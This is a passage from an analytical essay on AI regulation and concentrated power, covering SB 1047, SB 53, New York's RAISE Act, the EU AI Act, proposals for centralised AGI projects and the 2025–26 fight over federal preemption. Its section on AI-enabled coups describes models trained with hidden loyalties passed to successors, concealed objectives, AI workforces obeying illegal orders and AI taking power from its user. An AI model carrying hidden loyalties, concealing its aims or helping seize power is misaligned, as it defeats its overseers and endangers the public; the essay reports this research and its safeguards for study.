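| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | Supported | Hinton wanted a law "with real teeth" | Office of Senator Scott Wiener |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Opposed | Critics feared for start-ups and open models | CalMatters |
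| Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist | Critical | Expected harm to research | *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* |

The pattern of support and opposition counts heavily against simple capture. In Stigler's theory an industry acquires its regulation, but most of the AI industry tried to stop SB 1047. The two developers that came out in favour, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, were challengers to OpenAI and Google, and the bill would have bound them as well. The people who made the charge of capture also had money at stake. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned part of OpenAI, so it is hard to see them simply as defenders of small companies against large ones. Academics were also divided, with some of the most eminent on opposite sides.

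A firm can dislike a rule and still suffer less from it than its smaller rivals do, as Peltzman argued about medicines, so opposition from big companies does not prove that a law would have left competition unharmed. If writing the safety plan, running the tests and paying the auditor cost a company of any size $2 million a year, to use an invented figure, a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01 per cent.

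But the first company would have owed nothing under SB 1047 unless it had trained a covered model. To do that from scratch, it would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing, and the $2 million would have added less than 2 per cent to its training bill. A company that could raise $100 million for computing could probably raise another $2 million. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reports that Wiener gave a similar answer, that the thresholds exempted most smaller start-ups.

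Lawsuits would have been a less predictable cost. Google could pay damages of $500 million out of about two days' profit, whereas a new competitor might go bankrupt, and its investors would know this beforehand. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, argued instead that the bill would favour models built on the incumbents' models over entirely new ones. This is less convincing, because a new model that cost less than $100 million to train was exempt as well.

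On this evidence, SB 1047 gives little support to step 2 of the opponents' argument if that step is about the number of developers. It gives more support if the step is about how many people hold a strong model's weights, because those people depended on a large developer's willingness to publish them.

### Europe's exemption for open models

European legislators addressed the open-source objection with an exemption in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, is exempt from the first two duties.

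The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer successfully contests that presumption, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. The threshold is a tenth of California's and has no cost condition, although the Assembly committee called the two comparable. Training Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

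The European Commission also set a threshold for when a fine-tuner becomes responsible. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the start-up in the earlier example had begun with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations, it would have stayed below this threshold at $2 million and crossed it at $40 million, as in California.

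The exemption makes sense for small models, whose developers would otherwise do paperwork with little benefit. It offers much less to people who want open weights as a check on concentrated power, because they need powerful models to be open, and the Act gives open models no special treatment at the frontier.

### From training costs to revenue

Newsom signed a successor, Wiener's SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but imposes the heaviest duties on those that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within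 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

Wiener left the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audit and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk out of SB 53. A company that publishes weights therefore has to disclose how it manages the risks, but the law doesn't make it answerable for everything strangers do with the weights. This meets most of the open-source objection, but it gives up the part of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous release.

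New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold based on training costs and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows, and an office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

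A revenue threshold addresses the complaint about small companies more directly than a limit on training costs. The hypothetical $2 million would be at most 0.4 per cent of the revenue of any company subject to the full duties. But revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. SB 1047 would have covered such a company as soon as it trained a large enough model, whereas SB 53 can exempt it from the heaviest duties while its revenue is below the threshold.

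The large laboratories were friendlier to these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept companies' federal or European safety commitments in place of separate state duties. Both companies spoke well of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, though they still wanted a federal law. By then the Trump administration was trying to override state AI rules.

Their support makes the charge of regulatory capture somewhat stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little to their obligations and made less careful competitors do the same. But those competitors are mostly other very large companies, and the public benefits when they are more open about their risks. SB 53 also doesn't give existing companies control over who may enter the industry, which Stigler thought was what an industry most wants from the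 state. A newcomer needs no permit and has few duties under the law until it is rich.

SB 813, another Californian proposal, deserves more suspicion. The 2025 version, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or damage. Supporters hoped that expert certifiers would keep up with the technology better than officials could. But because developers could have chosen among competing certifiers, the certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient, and people injured as a result of their mistakes would have found it harder to win compensation. An established company would also have found it easier to get a certificate than a volunteer project that publishes its weights would. The bill did not pass that year.

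A laboratory's endorsement is therefore a reason to read a bill closely, whether SB 813 or a later one such as Illinois's SB 315. A duty to publish safety plans gives the laboratories very little power over anyone else, but protection from lawsuits or a rule that keeps newcomers out would give them the kind of advantage Stigler described.

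## Proposals to put superintelligence under a single authority

California and New York adopted laws that leave AI development to several competing companies. Some people who expect superintelligence think even a few competitors are too many. They want one authority to build the most powerful systems, or to police everyone who might misuse them. Opponents of oversight fear this outcome most. Its proponents have serious reasons, but they disagree about who should be in charge.

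### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one only by luck.

His main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Nor could they have collected all the glass. Any of the few people who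 want to destroy a city could then have done it.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. They are dangerous because states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing a crime in secret, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing under these conditions, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

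Milder remedies work only against some black balls. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Governments can restrict access to uranium but not to a material as common as glass. Background checks on laboratory staff help only while the technology requires a laboratory. Bostrom thinks that for general protection, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing mass murder, and a global authority would have to be able to make every state do so. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

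He does not recommend building it, and he gives no verdict on whether the protection would be worth the danger. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. Surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a faction that captured it might never let anyone try a better system. But waiting for a black ball to appear is also risky, because the surveillance would take years to build and a blogger could publicise the discovery in a day. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

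Bostrom also suggests that governments could restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies that sell DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy one. Developers of closed models sell AI in much the same way. This is far less oppressive than making everyone wear a camera, but it works only while nobody outside those companies has the machines or the model weights. Once many people have downloaded a dangerous model, a government that wanted to stop them from using it would have to inspect their computers. Supporters of closed weights can therefore argue to libertarians that limiting publication now may prevent much more intrusive policing later. Libertarians can accept this argument and still deny that any particular model is a black ball.

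### National and international projects

Bostrom's authority would police technology and need not develop any itself, but others want a single project to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It recommended long-term government contracts for AI companies, so private firms could still have done much of the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this call as a sign that the American government might centralise AI development.

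Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a longer case. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence". He argued mainly that private companies have weak security, so a hostile state could steal their systems, and that competition pushes them to neglect safety, so people might lose control of the technology. He also expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", which he did not want China to gain first. He therefore agreed with step 1 of the argument made by opponents of oversight but drew the opposite conclusion.

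Aschenbrenner mainly predicted that the state would take control whether anyone liked it or not. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises that rising investment will produce AGI and that armies will need it, but disputes that the state must then take over the research and the data centres. The objection is reasonable, since governments buy most of their weapons from private contractors. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 most of his technology forecasts were doing well, but most of his political prescriptions had not been carried out. The laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. His deadline had not passed, however, and in 2026 Washington did take the much smaller step of restricting access to Anthropic's strongest models.

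A third group of proposals would have governments build AGI together. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, examines this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. One note, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

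These proposals would put very different people in control. An American project would answer to the president and the officials he appointed. An international one would answer to several governments, which could block one another. A single superpower would suffice for Bostrom's purposes if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. Someone in Brazil might accept an international project with a Brazilian seat on its board and regard an American one as a foreign monopoly. The arguments for one proposal also do not apply to the others. Aschenbrenner's wish to beat China is not a reason to support a joint project, and a joint project would end the race only if China joined it.

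### How a few people could seize power

All these plans assume that whoever holds control will not abuse it. In a report for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues explain how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They assume AI much stronger than the systems of 2025, and better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup.

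One mechanism is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse orders or tell the press. A leader who replaced these people with obedient machines would no longer need their consent. This could happen without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

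AI systems can also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army might buy one of them. In 2025 researchers could already train models to conceal their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection depends heavily on what investigators can examine. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

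The last mechanism is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Davidson and colleagues illustrate its scale with an estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of an AI. A chief executive with sole access to them would have more help with strategy or hacking than any government has today.

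Such access could narrow in two ways. First, one company might pull ahead of the others, especially once AI did the company's research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring three years' worth of progress from better software alone. In that case, a four-month lead would resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Second, access could narrow within the company. Researchers need the newest models to do their jobs, but if AI replaced them, they would lose that access, while the chief executive could keep it.

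The report's most detailed scenario concerns a centralised American project. In 2030 the government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of building superintelligence. He replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has the AI build secret loyalties into every later system, and no outside organisation is advanced enough to find them. When the president moves towards war, army robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. The scenario illustrates a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, though it is not evidence that this will happen. Strong security that keeps foreign spies out of a project can also prevent outsiders from seeing what its director is doing.

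A dictator who used AI to seize power might soon lose it to the AI, if the AI had aims of its own. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, argued that the would-be dictator would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could hardly use other people to supervise it. On this account, an attempted coup makes loss of control over AI more likely, though supporters of oversight usually treat loss of control and tyranny as separate dangers.

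### Rules against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend several protections:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get round a laboratory's security.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties and be able to examine the training data and, ideally, the code.
- Nobody, including the chief executive, should be able to alter a model or use an unrestricted version of it unobserved.
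- Armies should buy AI from several independent developers, and should divide command of it so that no one person controls enough to stage a coup.
- Developers should disclose what their strongest internal models can do to auditors, many of their own employees, and legislators from all major parties.

They want governments to impose the developers' duties through procurement, regulation and legislation. They also suggest a developer might need approval before certain dangerous projects or deployments, which would amount to licensing in those cases. Anyone who takes step 3 of the opponents' argument seriously therefore has a reason to support some strict rules on development. An audit of internal models would also directly address the risk from the insiders Howard feared.

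The report also favours wide access, but only to some capabilities. It proposes sharing strategic and general intellectual abilities with the public where possible, since one political party with a superhuman campaign adviser is more dangerous than all parties with one. People who protect critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Military research would stay restricted, and several government bodies would supervise it. A developer cannot divide up access like this after publishing a model's weights, because everyone who downloads them gets every ability the model has.

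A head of state might remove the protections first. Davidson and colleagues concede this, but they expect some protections to survive, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own and legislators who would lose influence have a reason to resist. They also think many leaders would seize power only if it were easy. This is plausible, but a libertarian could answer that officials rarely need to rewrite a contract when they can pressure the supplier, as they did with AT&T in 1992.

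In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) also argues that automating the work of soldiers and officials removes a check on government, since most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. He doubts that new laws alone could restrain a government with superintelligence, and he would give legislatures and courts their own AI to help supervise it. He wants a system that would survive the election of a would-be tyrant. A single project serving only the executive branch could not provide that protection, because the people checking the president would depend on the president's AI.

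### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging Western AGI projects with leaving several to compete. It concludes most firmly that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. It also tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation could do some of that too, and competition sometimes encourages companies to expose each other's faults. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead, which could give it time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might centralise in response and catch up, and a project created to beat China would be politically difficult to stop.

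The effect on theft is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but spies would try harder to break into it. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects if it chose to, but admits that it lacks expertise here. Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on whether a single project would be more secure, since poor security was one of his main reasons for a government takeover.

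A single project would more clearly concentrate power. No Western rival would have the knowledge to check its systems or a commercial reason to offer the public something better, and the project would work more closely with the government. Its designers could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by limiting its right to make money or lobby politicians. Forethought doubts that these limits would hold once the project became very powerful. A monopoly that shares its technology under a government policy can stop when the policy changes, because it has no competitors forcing it to sell good products to survive.

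Economies of scale reduce the number of competitors, as OpenAI's history shows, but Forethought does not think they make a single project inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Forethought also suggests that a law could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage without forcing it to share its strongest model. Many libertarians would object to forcing a company to sell its property, even to prevent a monopoly.

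Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many others would. Someone who puts the risk much higher could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single careful project. Forethought thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions for governing several projects is to require a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model, so its preference for competition does not imply opposition to licensing.

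### Naam's case for plural AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, wants far more people to have powerful AI. In *Plural AI*, an interview published in November 2026, he argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that wide access can make people safer. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States at age three, and he thinks people with such a background tend to fear the concentration of power more than its spread.

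Naam classes AI with information technologies such as the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church must therefore control the presses. Naam thinks the pope had good reason to fear for the Church, since Martin Luther soon used printing to break its monopoly, but no good reason to fear for the world. The example is a good warning about the motives of authorities, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because no one could use a printing press to kill the population of a city.

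On security, he expects software to favour defenders in the long run, but thinks attacks will get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. Organisations therefore need wide access to AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. He adds that many attackers now use closed commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed, so closing the weights would not stop them. Both points are fair, though they concern software. A hospital can patch its software overnight, but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. Buterin's defensive accelerationism exists because biological defences still have to be built.

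Naam considers competition among several closed developers much safer than one laboratory. He says open weights add further protection, but he does not insist that every model be open. He doubts that one company will dominate, partly because customers can easily switch from one language model to another. He would also like developers to check their systems with each other's AI. Davidson and colleagues similarly advise buying military AI from several suppliers.

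Asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam said he would have to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition is demanding, and it covers only a model acting alone, whereas Bostrom's main worry is a person who uses a technology to kill millions. On misuse, Naam argues that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed solutions could themselves lead to totalitarianism. Someone who accepts both claims still has to compare the danger of misuse with the danger of totalitarianism.

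### A thousand holders or one

Suppose *n* people or organisations hold a powerful system, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the risk is 0.1 per cent with one holder and about 63 per cent with 1,000.

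Suppose instead that a single authority holds the system and has a probability *q* of abusing it to seize permanent power. If that would be as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is the safer choice whenever *q* is below 63 per cent. If *q* is 20 per cent, the authority is safer than any group of more than about 223 holders. This is the strongest argument for central control, because it doesn't require the authority to be especially trustworthy. If permanent tyranny would be worse than the catastrophe, *q* should be given more weight.

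**Defence** changes the result a great deal. If defenders stop 90 per cent of attempts, *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent.

| Holders | Total risk with no defence | Defenders stop 90% of attempts | Defenders stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A thousand holders facing defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts pose the same risk as ten holders facing none. If defenders need wide access to build such defences, as Naam believes, restricting access could raise the risk. But if the weapon is an engineered virus and no vaccine exists, the first column is closer to the truth.

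**Correlated behaviour** matters because the formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the technology cannot cause a catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that it is a black ball, in which case each holder has a 10 per cent chance of causing one. The average risk per holder is still 0.1 per cent, but the total for 1,000 holders is now only about 1 per cent, because most of the uncertainty is about the technology they share. Cutting the number of holders to ten would reduce the total only to about 0.65 per cent. Bostrom similarly thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the danger from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people in that group it would take to devastate civilisation.

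Rival laboratories can also be a weaker safeguard against a coup when their decisions are correlated. Suppose three laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of being willing to help with a coup, and any one of them could stop the other two. The chance that all three would help is 0.1 per cent if they decide independently, but it could be as high as 10 per cent if one president can give orders to all of them. The same applies if the laboratories use copies of one model with a hidden loyalty.

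The best reply to Naam's case for open weights is that **computing power is unequal**. A pamphlet works as well for a peasant as for a bishop, but the owner of a model can do more with it by buying more chips. Suppose each copy of a system needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A company with 10²³ could run 100 million copies. A thousand smaller holders with 10¹⁷ each could run 100 copies each, or 100,000 in all. The company would run 1,000 times as many copies as all the smaller holders combined, even though they would have the same weights.

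More computing power can also make each copy perform better. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, describes how developers improve performance by using more computing power while a model is working, chiefly by having it reason at length before it answers. Davidson and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20 to around 80 per cent as it used more computing power. They warn that people who share a model could still gain exclusive access to dangerous abilities if they had most of the computing power needed to run it well.

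Open weights could then leave people exposed to both misuse by one of many small holders and domination by the largest. With 1,000 holders and defences that stop 90 per cent of attempts, the risk from misuse is 9.5 per cent. If the largest company still has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power, the combined risk is 1 − (0.905 × 0.8), or about 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under a single authority. Open weights would be safer only if they cut the largest company's chance from 20 per cent to below about 12 per cent.

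A newspaper or an opposition party might be able to examine a suspicious law or detect forged evidence with far fewer than 100 million copies. Small holders may also lack the computing power to cause some catastrophes, which would lower *p*. But a hundred copies would be little use against a company's army of drones. Rivals with comparable computing power would offer much better protection, which fits Naam's view that competition between large developers comes first and open weights add to it.

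## The campaign to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 congressional Republicans and the Trump administration tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Most libertarian think tanks supported them, because they feared that conflicting rules from fifty legislatures would stifle the technology. Other people who fear concentrated power, including some libertarians, wanted the states to keep their authority as a check on the federal government and the AI companies.

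### Preemption and the ten-year moratorium

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would bar states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes.

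In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the free-market R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer (2025) stressed that the moratorium would still have let states apply general laws to AI. For example, a state could have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but could not have placed special duties on chatbot companies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that when Congress displaces state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, which the moratorium did not do. Frazier and Thierer cited precedents for displacing state laws without replacing them, such as a 1998 law against special taxes on internet access and the 1978 deregulation of airlines, when Congress barred states from controlling fares and routes. But the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft after deregulation. A law about whether a model could help someone make a weapon is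 more like a rule on aircraft safety than one on fares, and no federal agency was responsible for that kind of safety in AI.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states that did not comply would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund. The committee's Democrats disagreed, warning that the condition put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk. The moratorium was then shortened from ten years to five, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated that compromise but then abandoned it, saying that it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

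On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after the compromise collapsed. But the opposition was broad. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents.

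### The libertarian case for preemption

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued later in 2025 that AI is "almost always a matter of interstate, not intrastate, commerce". By then states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and passed over 160. Cato thought the cost of complying with each state's rules would make it harder for companies that sell nationwide to compete, "particularly for smaller players". It was more worried about states that regulate the models themselves. A developer might withdraw a product nationwide to avoid breaking one state's law, so that state's legislature would in effect decide for the whole country.

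Frazier and Thierer made a similar argument from history, writing that the early internet had flourished with neither "a federal internet bureau nor 50 different state computer control commissions". States that wanted to experiment could still pass laws that applied to every technology.

The argument about cost is persuasive for laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI, but it is weak for laws on frontier models. Frazier and Thierer cited New York's RAISE Act as an example of a burden on "smaller labs and startups", but the bill already exempted developers that had not spent heavily on training.

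The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

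Some libertarians also want the courts to act without waiting for Congress. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a test for when a state law wrongly interferes with national commerce. One precedent Frazier cites is a Supreme Court decision against Arizona's limits of 14 cars on passenger trains and 70 on freight trains. The Court held that train length needed one national rule or none. Frazier admits that no single source endorses his test as a formal doctrine. Recent law is not very favorable to it either, because in 2023 the Court let California keep its ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

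### Trump's order and the libertarians who objected

In late 2025 House Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave several officials new tasks:

- The Attorney General would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
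- The Commerce Secretary would identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

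Trump's advisers also had to draft a bill for Congress to preempt state AI laws. The bill could not preempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on states' own use of AI.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that a president cannot repeal a state law, because the Constitution gives him no such power and Congress had not delegated it. Lawsuits and funding threats can still put pressure on a state. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. But the lawsuits may not have been the reason, because Polis had supported the federal moratorium a year earlier.

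R Street welcomed the order. Cato, reviewing a leaked draft, was more cautious and warned that making "legislation" by executive order "raises concerns regardless of the administration". It also disliked the FTC's role. This part of the order shows most clearly how preemption could itself concentrate power. A state that makes a model give false answers interferes with free speech, but a federal agency that decides which answers are true would have power over the answers of every model in the country.

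Other free-market writers went further. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* concedes that the state laws are confusing but calls them "federalism working as intended". It applies Hayek's objection to central planning to a technology that changes every week, arguing that a national rule would impose the "misconceptions of a small political elite" on everyone, long after experience had shown them to be wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI order* warns that federal rules could be worse than some state ones, "especially when borders can still be crossed". Reason (2025), which favours preemption, reported that the Republican representatives Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it as federal overreach.

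These libertarians disagree with Cato less than they seem to. The Daily Economy would accept Congress barring states from restricting AI as long as no federal agency gained new powers, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks such "clean preemption" would be best but is probably unattainable. They mainly doubt that the federal government would block state regulation without then regulating AI itself.

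A company can move its offices out of California far more easily than out of the United States, but it still has to obey California's law on what it sells there. A developer that publishes model weights has even less choice, because it cannot keep a downloadable file out of one state. The strictest state could therefore set the rules for an open-weight model everywhere, which gives people who value open weights a stronger reason than most to want some limit on state laws.

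### Fear of concentration as a reason to regulate

Many conservatives opposed preemption because they wanted more regulation of AI companies. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, Cochrane (2025) objected that Congress would stop states from enforcing sensible safeguards. The Blaze's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big ugly AI betrayal* claimed that a ban on state laws would give power to "unelected federal bureaucrats".

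That claim does not fit the 2025 moratorium very well, because the moratorium would have given no agency new authority over AI models and would mostly have left the companies with fewer rules. Blackburn's complaint about exploitation was more accurate.

Left-wing critics of monopoly reached the same conclusion. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* calls the states "the only effective policy levers we have against that concentration of power". "Only" is an exaggeration, since federal competition law also exists, but enforcing that law depends on an administration that may be friendly to the companies.

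The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, drew attention to the companies' dependence on government. In its introduction to an interview with its co-director Sarah West, the interviewer argues that technology leaders denounce the state while seeking federal contracts and land for their data centres: "Not so libertarian if you ask me!" A consistent libertarian can agree, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute also wants Congress to ban subsidies and public-private partnerships in AI. But many anti-monopolists want the state to restrain the companies, while libertarians want competitors to do it.

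These critics accept step 3 of the opponents' argument, that nobody can reliably check the few who control AI, but they want more governments to do the checking. The disclosure laws of California and New York suit that purpose fairly well, since neither requires a licence. When several states enforce such laws, one captured regulator can't hide a company's failures as easily, although companies must then answer to each state.

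### Dean Ball's exception

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, calls himself a classical liberal, which he considers a more reflective kind of libertarian. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on algorithmic discrimination and pricing. He also opposes pauses in development and doubts that AI will kill everyone.

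He makes one exception, for catastrophes caused by people who misuse advanced AI. His example is a cyberattack that uses one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest harms. This is a good answer to Howard and other opponents of licensing who rely on liability.

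Ball's other main reason is political. He expects the security agencies to try to control frontier AI once they understand what it can do, and cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an early sign. He says most libertarians have responded by denying the danger, which at best delays state control a little. He would rather define the state's role narrowly before officials define it for themselves. He regards a state monopoly on advanced AI as "the ultimate dystopia", so he wants private institutions to stand between the government and the laboratories.

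The prediction may be right even if the remedy fails. A small role could satisfy the security agencies, but it could also give them staff and legal powers that they later expand. A reader commenting on the essay raised this worry about a planned White House order on reviewing models before release. Ball's private institutions could also be too lenient, as SB 813's certifiers might have been.

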